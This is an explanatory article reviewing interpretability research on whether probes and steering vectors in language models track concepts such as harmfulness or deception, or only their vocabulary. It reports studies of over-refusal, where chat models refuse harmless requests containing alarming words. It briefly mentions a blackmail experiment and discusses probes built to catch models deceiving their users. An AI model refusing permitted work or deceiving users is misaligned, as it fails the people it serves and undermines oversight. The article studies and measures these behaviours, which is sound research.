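The requests in the last two columns were all harmless, so the difference between those columns must come from the phrasing. Individual words matter too, since the probes flagged 40 to 80% of the safe requests in XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

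These figures don't show that the probes ignored harm completely. A probe labels a text malicious when its score passes a cutoff. If the bomb request scores 0.95, the bread request 0.70 and a typical everyday instruction 0.10, a cutoff of 0.50 flags both the bomb and bread requests, even though the probe scores the bomb request higher. Wang and colleagues could have checked for such a difference by calculating an AUROC for the original requests against their cleaned versions. They do plot the activations along their main directions of variation, and the two kinds of request lie close together there, but a difference along a direction with less variation wouldn't appear in such a plot.

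### Is the fault in the model or in the probe?

Either harm or phrasing was enough to separate the two sets in the training data, so training did not favour probes that track harm over probes that track phrasing. A model could represent harmfulness well and still yield a probe that mostly tracks something else, as with the hypothetical curiosity vector that picked up on attics.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models do understand harm, because they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether requests were safe. But this test used original malicious and everyday requests, of the same kinds that a word counter can tell apart. The cleaned versions would have been a much better test of the models as well as the probes.

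Probe accuracy at different layers offers another clue. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained probes to separate 300 AdvBench requests from 300 Alpaca instructions in Llama 3 8B and two modified versions of it. Accuracy was about 99.7% at an early, a middle and the final layer. If the task required understanding the whole request, we might expect probes at later layers to be noticeably more accurate. The paper cautions that the result doesn't establish that the probe detects harm or that the model uses the same information to decide how to respond.

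Better training data seems to help. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself, which pairs its 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use similar words. For example, the question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. He tested each probe on a type of prompt excluded from its training data. The probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 across four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text.

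The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, another collection, which has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but aren't and 655 toxic ones. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 there, against 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but also 29 to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

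These results are hard to interpret exactly for two reasons. OR-Bench's labels came from an automatic moderation process, so some of the false alarms could be labelling errors. Tsatsos's text classifiers counted words or short strings of characters, which the pain study suggests is a weak stand-in for vocabulary, and averaged word vectors might have closed more of the gap.

Tsatsos's results also help to explain the worst failures in *False Sense of Security*. When Wang and colleagues trained a probe on one malicious dataset and tested it on another, it detected between 0 and 43% of the malicious requests. Scores from different datasets can fall in different ranges, so a probe can rank cases fairly well but have its cutoff in the wrong place. In Tsatsos's study, a cutoff that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, although the probes still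 tended to rank toxic prompts above harmless ones.

### Asking the model to classify the request first

In October 2026, David and Fomin, who work at the security company Zenity, published a partial reply, *Prompted to Discriminate*. They kept the same kind of probe but changed what the model was doing when they read its activations. After each user's message, they added a short instruction telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and they trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction.

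They used 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious requests, and always tested the probe on a dataset it hadn't seen in training. The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 89.8 to 93.6 out of 100. The gain was 3.2 points in Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5 9B, which had less room to improve. Some datasets showed larger gains, such as HarmBench, where the AUROC of Llama's probe rose from 80.9 to 91.1.

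Asking the model to sort the input into two unexplained classes, "A" and "B", worked about as well as naming the classes malicious and benign, with gains of 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma. An unrelated sentence about the ocean made no difference in Llama and helped a little in Gemma. So the improvement in ranking seems to come from asking for a classification, whatever the classes are. Naming malicious and benign did help when the cutoff allowed only 1% false alarms. At that cutoff, Llama's probe caught 19.6 percentage points more of the malicious requests than it did without an instruction, while the "A" and "B" version caught 8.4 points fewer.

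These results show some of the generalisation that Wang and colleagues found missing, but they don't establish what the probes detect. David and Fomin didn't test the cleaned datasets and don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Their malicious requests came from collections of attacks and most of the benign ones came from ordinary chat and instructions, so the probe could still have relied on differences in phrasing. The added instruction is the same in every message, so it can't itself distinguish malicious requests from benign ones, but it may make those differences easier for the probe to detect.

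### When models refuse harmless requests

The probes' mistakes could all come from how researchers trained the probes, but refusals are the model's own responses. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, a problem called over-refusal.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much a single word contributes. They tested eight open Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model tended to refuse. In each prompt, they replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. In the Python question, this would mean changing "kill" to "stop".

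This one change reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little to do with the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drop. The synonyms were meant to preserve the request, so a model that responded only to what the user wanted should have treated both versions the same way. Other language models checked that the meaning stayed the same, but no people did, so it may have changed in some prompts.

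The synonym test changes the vocabulary but keeps the case the same, while the dose test changes the case and keeps almost the same vocabulary. A detector that followed the concept would respond only to the change of dose. These eight models' refusals respond somewhat to vocabulary, but changing one word reduced refusal by at most 28 points on prompts the models tended to refuse. Other words or the topic as a whole presumably accounted for much of the remaining refusal.

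The effect of a word also depends on the prompt it is added to. The team added each of 71,583 words to the end of harmless prompts and ranked the words by how far they moved the activations of Qwen3.5 4B along a direction associated with refusal. The rankings from two halves of a set of prompts that the model tended to refuse were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation with the ranking from prompts that the model normally answered was only 0.32, whereas a word average, which gives each word a fixed effect, would produce about the same ranking for any set of prompts. The word "bomb" was in the top 3% on the first set and only in the top 30% on the second.

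Some of these refusals may be more reasonable than they look. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita took the ten words that moved the activations furthest on the second set and added them to other harmless prompts that Qwen3.5 4B almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In nearly all of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. If a question about cooking ends with a term for a violent crime, the user's intent is unclear, and a person might hesitate too. The synonym test avoids this problem because both versions are ordinary requests.

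Over-refusal has become harder to measure with the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models on prompts from ten public collections, describes the classic over-refusal sets as close to saturated. Measuring how much vocabulary still affects such models would require harmless prompts that are harder for them to recognise as harmless.

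## Does the representation that best summarises a concept also drive behaviour?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that later layers may never use the information a probe reads. So even a direction that tracks a concept rather than its vocabulary may not influence the model's answers.

In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), two numbers in the activations both equal 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent. If later layers use only the second number, a probe on the first is perfectly accurate, but changing that first number has no effect on the output.

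### Vectors that carry a task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can continue with "dirty", although the prompt doesn't name the task. The paper found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. Attention heads, of which Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120, are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head adds its own vector to the activations.

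A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer. If an experimenter adds the antonym function vector while a model reads "fast:" with no examples, the model may answer "slow".

Because function vectors work in such different settings, researchers have often taken them to represent the concept itself. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this assumption on seven relations between words, such as antonym, category (apple → fruit) and cause (rain → wet). These concepts are much simpler than curiosity or deception, because their cases are pairs of words. The study used 50 prompts per concept in each of three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice) and four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

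### Two ways to choose the heads

The team found the heads for function vectors by activation patching. They recorded each head's average output on normal antonym prompts. Then they broke the pattern in a prompt, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", and ran the model again with one head's output set to its recorded average. The head's score is the change in the probability of the right answer:

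$$\text{effect} = p(\text{dirty} \mid \text{broken prompt, head patched}) - p(\text{dirty} \mid \text{broken prompt})$$

If patching a head raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 25%, the head scores 0.20 on that prompt. A head's overall score is its average over all prompts, concepts and formats. Most heads scored about zero.

Their other method, representational similarity analysis, measures how similar a head's outputs are for each pair of prompts, without using the model's answers. It then correlates these similarities with a list that has a 1 for each pair with the same concept and a 0 for every other pair. Prompts with the same concept can have different formats. For example, an open-ended antonym prompt might end with "happy →", while a multiple-choice one offers "(a) funny (b) sad" and requires a letter as the answer. The table shows two invented heads, P and Q, on four prompts.

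| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Category open-ended, category multiple choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, category open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple choice, category multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, category multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple choice, category open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

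Head P's outputs group by concept, so its correlation is 1, while head Q's group by format and its correlation is −0.5. This calculation doesn't show whether either head affects the answer.

Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a Concept Vector. The capitalised term is narrower than "concept vector" in general. It uses only a few heads, selected because their outputs stay similar when the format changes, while a difference in means uses all of a layer's activations and may come from texts in a single format.

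### The driving vectors depend on the format

Function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same concept were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero). They grouped by question type, with an average similarity of 0.90 within a group. Concept Vectors grouped mainly by concept, though they kept some trace of question type (0.55). Function vectors still grouped by question type when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself, so the need to answer with a letter doesn't explain the difference.

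The two methods also selected different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two top-20 lists had no heads in common, and in the other models they shared between one and four. The top-100 lists overlapped more than random lists would. They shared 6 heads in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 2 expected by chance, and 28 in the 8-billion-parameter version, which has 1,024 heads, compared with about 10. Heads that track the concept are therefore more likely than others to affect the answer.

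To compare the vectors' effects, the team wrote prompts that mixed two tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating into French, and steered the model towards the antonym. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet" before steering. The table shows the next tokens whose probability rose most with steering, in percentage points.

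| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French antonyms of "salty", so the French function vector carried both the right concept and the language. The multiple-choice vector mainly carried the answer's format.

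The averages follow the same pattern as this single query. Function vectors had larger effects when they came from the same format as the test prompts. Concept Vectors usually had smaller effects, but these were more consistent across formats. With Concept Vectors, the output language also still depended on the prompt. When the antonym examples were in Spanish, Concept Vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym.

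Function vectors' dependence on format isn't necessarily a flaw, because a component that produces an answer has to help determine whether it will be an English word, a French word or a letter. A component that only registers that the examples are antonyms can ignore the answer's format. More complex concepts could work similarly. A model might have one representation that responds to deception in any kind of text, while its answers depend on others specific to, say, reviewing contracts or giving advice. However, nobody has shown this for deception.

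### From "the models use" to "do not drive"

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), by the same three researchers, examined whether models use the information in Concept Vectors. When the researchers added the vectors to the two Llama models on prompts that mixed two tasks, the antonym became more likely, and they concluded that "the models use" the vectors. The 2026 paper reports similar steering effects but concludes that Concept Vectors don't appear to drive behaviour in these tasks.

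The change is justified because the steering results fit both conclusions. In the earlier paper, Concept Vectors also did badly when the prompt had no examples, producing the right answer only 14% of the time in the smaller Llama and 2% in the larger one, compared with 50% and 58% for function vectors. They could strengthen a concept the prompt had already suggested, but rarely triggered the task on their own.

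Patching within one format might favour heads specific to that format, so the 2026 paper also tests copying outputs from one format into broken prompts in another. None of the top five heads in any of the six combinations was among the top five Concept Vector heads. Two of the combinations provide little evidence about any head, though, because no head raised the probability of a right multiple-choice answer by more than 0.02. Patching one head at a time could also miss heads that matter only as a group.

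In the earlier paper, Concept Vectors sometimes identified the right relation when the model's answer was wrong, which is another reason to separate representing a concept from answering correctly. This is weak evidence that the model ignores the vectors, because it could recognise that a prompt asks for antonyms without knowing the opposite of a particular word.

Models can also succeed when this method finds no shared representation. For "previous" and "next", no head's score exceeded 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for the verbal concepts. Llama 3.1 70B still got 98% of questions right about items in familiar lists, such as which day follows Monday, and 62% on abstract sequences. But when it had to continue letter patterns in a shuffled alphabet, its accuracy fell from 35% to zero as the shuffling increased. The researchers link this failure to the missing representation, although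 the model might represent the concepts in a form that their linear method can't detect.

### Removing the heads does some harm

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, found some evidence that models use Concept Vector heads. They tested 17 models on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, while setting the outputs of more and more heads to zero. Removing Concept Vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered it by up to 42.6 points more than random removal, and took fewer heads.

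This is a different task, and the largest loss from removing Concept Vector heads came only after almost a fifth of all heads had been removed. The random heads also came from any layer, so some of the damage may reflect which layers Concept Vector heads tend to be in. But removing Concept Vector heads was worse than removing random heads in every model. They seem to contribute to performance, though less than function vector heads do. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that Concept Vector heads might detect the concept for function vector heads to act on, or might serve as a backup. These experiments can't distinguish the two.

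Removing a direction can also mislead, because copies of the same information may remain elsewhere. Jiang tested this in small models on tasks such as keeping track of open brackets. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left, and it was almost always as accurate as the original. In one pretrained model, deleting the single direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting directions until no linear probe could detect the property destroyed nearly all of the model's performance. A small effect from removing one direction therefore doesn't show that a model can perform well without the information.

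Removing a direction can also change a model's behaviour without showing which part of the direction matters. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe for truth into features. Of the 200 features that best matched the probe's direction, only 22 were among the 200 to which the model's choice of "True" or "False" was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%. On held-out statements the rates were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The probe evidently uses some features that affect the answer and many that hardly do.

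### Human concepts in a chess model

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem outside language in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They examined a 270-million-parameter chess model that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They trained probes at four of its 18 layers to recognise six concepts that human players use, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. The probes' accuracy reached about 85% in early layers but was mostly 50–65% by layer 15. The researchers infer that the model's deeper layers, which they credit with its playing strength, develop "alien" representations.

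A less dramatic explanation for the decline is that the last layers have to evaluate a particular move, so a concept that helped earlier may no longer be needed in a readable form. Similarly, someone multiplying two large numbers in their head can forget the intermediate sums once they have the total. The early results may also come partly from the input, which lists every piece's position, and the study reports no probe on the raw board for comparison.

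Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. They report a 10–20% loss of accuracy, but their table shows smaller losses for probes trained on standard chess and tested on Chess960, between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Some loss is unsurprising on unfamiliar positions, and it could come from the probe as well as the model.

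The study includes no interventions, so it can't show whether any of the six concepts affects the model's moves. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) combines probes with interventions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but patching those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

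The chess result is a reason to test several layers of a language model, because the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the one that matters for the output. It doesn't suggest that human concepts also fade with depth in language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors, for example, responded correctly to "not" only in later layers. Human concepts are also less useful for choosing good chess moves than for predicting what people write.

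### What steering establishes

Successful steering shows that adding a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction to identify cases of the concept.

A strong enough push can make a representation change a model's behaviour even if it rarely does so in ordinary text. For example, a model might call a text deceptive when $a + 0.05b$ exceeds 0.5, where $a$ and $b$ both range from 0 to 1 in ordinary text. Since $b$ contributes at most 0.05, it almost never decides the answer. But if an experimenter adds 10 to $b$, the total rises by 0.5, and nearly every text counts as deceptive. In their 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues got the best results from Concept Vectors at ten times their natural size, whereas function vectors worked best without scaling.

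A steering vector can also work without resembling anything the model computes on its own. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked even though the model's own output stage could not decode the right answer from any layer of the unsteered model. A small neural network could decode it in five of those ten. In only three combinations was the answer decodable but steering unsuccessful. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) broke steering vectors for 950 concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model into sparse autoencoder features. The expected feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This may partly reflect poor autoencoder features, but it is a reason not to infer what a vector represents from its effect on behaviour.

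The same limit applies to steering values and emotions. For example, the blackmail experiment does not show how much the "desperate" direction contributed to the blackmail that occurred without steering.

Swapping activations between two real prompts, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with robins and orchids, avoids unnaturally strong interventions because both values occur in normal use. But a swap can still mislead, because replacing part of the activations can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, as happened in earlier work that Jiang cites.

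## How can a test for mismatches be built, and what can it show?

In ordinary text, cases of a concept and the word for it usually appear together, so a test for mismatches has to vary them separately. It also needs unusual cases, chosen before anyone knows which ones the representation picks out. Deception is a good concept to try this on, because researchers have built many probes for it and found several ways to make them fail. Researchers have carried out most parts of this design, but apparently never all of them for one concept, so the full design is still a proposal.

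### Deciding what counts as deception

The design starts with a definition of the concept, including what it excludes. For example, a speaker deceives someone by trying to make them believe something the speaker thinks is false. This definition includes true statements chosen to mislead, but excludes honest mistakes, shared jokes and an actor's lines.

Published studies disagree about some of these exclusions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models play characters such as a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the same model's answer as an ordinary assistant. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had models play roles such as a medieval peasant, and labelled the answers honest because the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A detector that flags every falsehood spoken in character would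 do well in von Klinski's test and badly in Gupta's. Either definition can be reasonable, depending on whether the aim is to protect users from false claims or to find attempts to mislead them.

Several people should then label a trial set independently and mark the borderline texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues had four annotators do this for ambition and envy. Agreement was 0.75 for both concepts on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then discarded texts whose label was in doubt, leaving 360 of 397 for ambition and 471 of 500 for envy.

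A test for mismatches should include texts that people disagree about how to label, but group them separately. If people split evenly over whether flattery is deception, neither classification by a probe counts as an error. But if the probe scores flattery as highly as outright fraud, it may be classifying more texts as deception than people would.

High agreement with human judgments doesn't guarantee sound labels. DeceptionBench reported 97.1% agreement, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the benchmark's scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge the answer.

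### Four groups of texts

Suppose Nadia is selling a car and has rebuilt its front after a crash. The buyer asks whether it has been in an accident. The story can continue in four ways:

| | Uses the label | Avoids the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Deception** | "The doors are original," she said. This was true, but it deceived him. | "The doors are original," she said. This was true, and he asked nothing more. |
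| **No deception** | "Yes, I rebuilt the front," she said. "Looks can be deceptive," he replied. | "Yes, I rebuilt the front," she said. He thanked her and asked the price. |

A real test would need perhaps a hundred such sets on different subjects, so that no single word or setting could determine the result. The people, setting and length should be as similar as possible within each set.

Suppose a probe's mean scores are 0.9 for texts with the label and a case, 0.6 for a case without the label, 0.5 for the label without a case, and 0.1 for neither. The average effect of each is then

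$$\text{case effect} = \frac{0.9+0.6}{2} - \frac{0.5+0.1}{2} = 0.45$$

$$\text{label effect} = \frac{0.9+0.5}{2} - \frac{0.6+0.1}{2} = 0.35$$

The probe responds to both, and only slightly more to the case. An ideal probe would have a label effect of zero.

An easier test could hide this. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the positive examples all name deception and the negatives never do, the group means are 0.9 and 0.1, and the AUROC is about 0.998. Comparing unlabelled cases with texts that only use the word gives an AUROC of about 0.64.

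A report should give the four means as well as the two effects. A probe with means of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a case effect of 0.4 and a label effect of 0.4, which makes it look much like the first probe. But it responds only when the word and the case occur together, so it would miss every case of deception where the word is absent.

### Setting truth against its usual companions

A label is only one of the things that may accompany a concept. Von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually goes with it:

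- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model becomes more likely to produce a false answer than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets. The right answer breaks the instruction, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, while the wrong answer follows it, as in "[11]".

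They also collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and some in character. In the original data, the true answers follow the assistant's prompt and the false ones follow a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They therefore made a second version that puts both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

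| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
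| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe: statements, plus questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the compliance results, every earlier probe in the comparison scored below 0.5, except one whose scores were inverted on some of the other tests. The probes that scored below 0.5 evidently responded more to whether the model had followed the instruction than to whether its answer was true.

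Such a dataset corresponds to the two groups in the four-group design that have only one of the two properties. The difference between their means is the case effect minus the label effect, which in the invented example is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.45 - 0.35 = 0.1$. So a high AUROC shows that truth has the larger effect, but the other property could still have some effect. To measure both effects, researchers would also need true answers that follow the instruction and false answers that break it.

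Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the new probe's perfect scores are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from these companions. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since it never trained on them. But there are probably other companions that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three special datasets but still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The study also tested only models with at most 70 billion parameters, and only in single exchanges, whereas models may drift into a character over a long conversation.

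### Looking for a pattern in the errors

The next step is to divide the texts by how typical they are of the concept. For deception, a flat lie about money is more typical than a true but misleading statement. Published work can help in listing the kinds of deception to include. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probe scores across 16 types, including overt lies, white lies and concealment. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from omission, and tests whether probes transfer between deception that researchers ask for and deception that a model produces unprompted.

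Gupta and colleagues supply near misses, texts that look like deception but aren't. They asked models to be sarcastic, to play a game of "wrong answers only", and to translate or recite a deceptive line. Two existing deception probes often flagged these texts, though the rate varied with the kind of text. The texts are worth checking before reuse, because one example meant to show an alien saying something false out of ignorance has the alien correctly name Russia as the largest country.

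Suppose two invented probes each judge 100 texts of each kind:

| Errors per 100 texts | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical deceptions missed | 5 | 20 |
| Atypical deceptions missed | 40 | 22 |
| Near misses flagged | 35 | 19 |
| Ordinary honest texts flagged | 4 | 23 |

Probes A and B have the same overall accuracy, with 84 errors each in 400 texts. Probe B's errors are spread evenly, while Probe A mostly fails on unusual deceptions and on honest texts that resemble deception. Probe A's errors therefore show a patterned mismatch, and the next step is to read the 40 missed texts to see what they have in common.

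Each group needs enough texts to distinguish a pattern from chance. With 100 texts in each group, the 35-point difference between Probe A's miss rates on atypical and typical cases has a standard error of about 5 points, but with 10 in each it would be about 17 points.

It also helps to train a second probe on new texts. Suppose each probe misses 40 of the same 100 atypical cases. If the misses are random, the probes should share about 16 of them. If they share 35, something about the shared cases is hard for this kind of probe. People should judge the same cases too, because a careful reader may also miss a misleading truth. Comparisons with people are rare. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which eight of nine safety benchmarks had no human baseline.

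### A dataset that avoids the label

Abdelwahab and colleagues' matched pairs cover ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, with 8,296 to 15,350 texts for each concept. Each pair was written from one template sentence. The team used a separate GPT-4o prompt to relabel every text, and kept only pairs with opposite labels. To stop the concept's name from giving away the answer, they also discarded any pair that contained a word stem such as "ambit" or "aspir".

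Probes on the last token at layer 15, in the middle of Llama 3 8B, were right 91% of the time for ambition, 90% for investigation, 96% for democracy and 95% for envy. Results were broadly similar in the six other models. But a probe on the average of the tokens' initial vectors, which contain no context, reached 87% for ambition, because the vocabulary left after removing the label was enough to sort most of the texts.

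The prompts probably made this easier, because they asked for positive examples in which the concept was "obvious" and negative examples with no connection to it, not even its opposite. The datasets therefore include texts that contain a case of the concept without its label and texts that contain neither, but none that contain the label without a case. They also include few of the atypical cases and near misses that would reveal a patterned mismatch.

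Another test used 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present in only two sentences in each story. On average, the last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 at those sentences and fell afterwards. A running average over the whole story showed no such pattern, which the team takes as evidence that the model does more than pool words. The running average is a weak baseline, though, because 30 unrelated sentences dilute the two relevant ones. Averaging only the words of the current sentence would be a better baseline.

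Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that one model wrote all the texts, so accuracy on held-out examples may not carry over to other writing. They checked only samples of the pairs against their templates, and say that subtler clues could remain. Students rather than expert linguists labelled the texts used to check GPT-4o's labels, and some labels were quite subjective. Only one annotator labelled the texts for investigation and democracy, so agreement between annotators could not be measured.

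### Testing parts of a concept separately

*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) examines whether a model has a concept by testing whether its representation of the concept covers new instances (abstraction), combines with other concepts (composition) and connects to measurements (grounding). The study tested eight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on direction, distance and topology (whether one place borders or lies within another). The questions were about wards, which are small electoral areas, in British cities.

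The abstraction test used a probe to identify which concept or combination of concepts a question was about. In one version, the probe was trained on words including "north", "close" and "within", then tested on whether it put "east", "far" and "borders" in the same respective categories. Probes on the Llama and Qwen models scored 80 to 83%, while those on the Mistral models scored 22 to 29%. When the questions were about an unfamiliar region, the scores were about 76% for the Llama and Qwen models and 38 to 42% for the Mistral models.

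These scores mostly concern labels. "Is X far from Y?" is a question about distance whether the places are 5 or 500 kilometres apart, so the probe can classify it without any information about which pairs are far apart. Static word embeddings might do well too, since "east" and "north" occur in similar contexts. The Mistral results are also suspicious because, even with familiar words and regions, these models scored only 53 to 58% on a task that one can solve by reading the question. Radouane and colleagues infer that Mistral represents the concepts less well, but a problem in how the probes handled Mistral's activations could also explain the low scores.

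For composition, the team compared the activations for a compound question, such as whether X is close to Y and west of it, with the sum of the activations for its parts. They also trained probes to predict the right answer and checked whether the scores for the parts added up to the score for the whole. On yes-or-no questions, the correlation was 0.98 or 0.99 for Llama and Qwen but only 0.33 to 0.53 for Mistral. Some similarity is inevitable, because the compound question and its parts name the same places and share most of their words. Comparing the compound question with the summed parts of a different question about the same places would show how much similarity comes from this overlap.

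To provide grounding, the prompt gave coordinates, bearings and distances, and stated the distance at which "close" became "far". The best average gain for any model was only 1.93 percentage points, and most accuracies on yes-or-no questions stayed near 50%. A model only had to compare two numbers to answer a distance question, so the failure may reflect how these small models use a prompt more than whether they connect "close" with kilometres.

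The distance questions also show why the extension has to come first. The dataset counted wards as close if they were within 47.76 kilometres of each other, a figure that the article calls the mean distance in one place and the median in another. Llama answered yes-or-no questions as though the limit were about 17 kilometres, which many people would find more natural for places in a city. Scoring its answers by that limit raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 70.0%. Some gain was likely because the team estimated the limit from the same answers, but part of the apparent error still came from the difference between the dataset's meaning of "close" and Llama's.

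Radouane and colleagues note that they covered only two regions, that spatial concepts may be simpler than others, and that they used only linear probes.

### Controls

A word-embedding baseline should use the same training and test texts as the probe. If averaged word vectors reach an AUROC of 0.60 on the hard comparison where the probe reached 0.64, little of the probe's performance can be credited to the model's use of context. Barenholtz's results on emotions suggest that the baseline can perform well even when the texts never name the concept.

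Shuffled labels are a weaker check. They can reveal a leak in the procedure, but they can't show whether a probe detects the concept or only its vocabulary. The researcher trains the probe on randomly reassigned labels and tests it on the true ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that accuracy fell to about 50%, which they take as a sign that the probe depends on a meaningful link between activations and labels. But a probe that only counted words would also fall to 50%.

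To test whether a probe has learned one writer's habits, researchers can have one model write the training texts and another write the test texts, with people or a third model labelling them. Scherbakov and colleagues did part of this by holding out one of their two writers. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same model outputs with different judges and cutoffs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Researchers should therefore fix the scoring rule before anyone sees the results.

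Some of the test texts should come from people who haven't seen the generated ones, since a model asked for examples of deception tends to supply obvious ones. If the aim is to catch a model deceiving its users, the texts must include the model's own replies as well as stories about Nadia, as in von Klinski and colleagues' study, because a model may represent its own deception differently from deception it reads about.

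### What each method can show

No method covers every kind of mismatch, and a failure usually has more than one explanation. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that detection and control don't always succeed together for deception either, so failed steering doesn't rule out a useful detector. The last column of the table shows what researchers have done and what is still a proposal.

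| Method | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Main blind spot | Done or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and application tasks | The model can state the concept and apply it to the cases tested | The model can't apply what it states, or the task needs some other skill | Nothing about the model's internal activity | Mancoridis and colleagues did this for 32 concepts; a human comparison is a proposal |
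| Self-consistency | The model's judgments agree with one another | At least one judgment is wrong, or the answers vary by chance | A consistent misconception passes | Mancoridis and colleagues did this with nine models; using atypical cases that the model didn't choose is a proposal |
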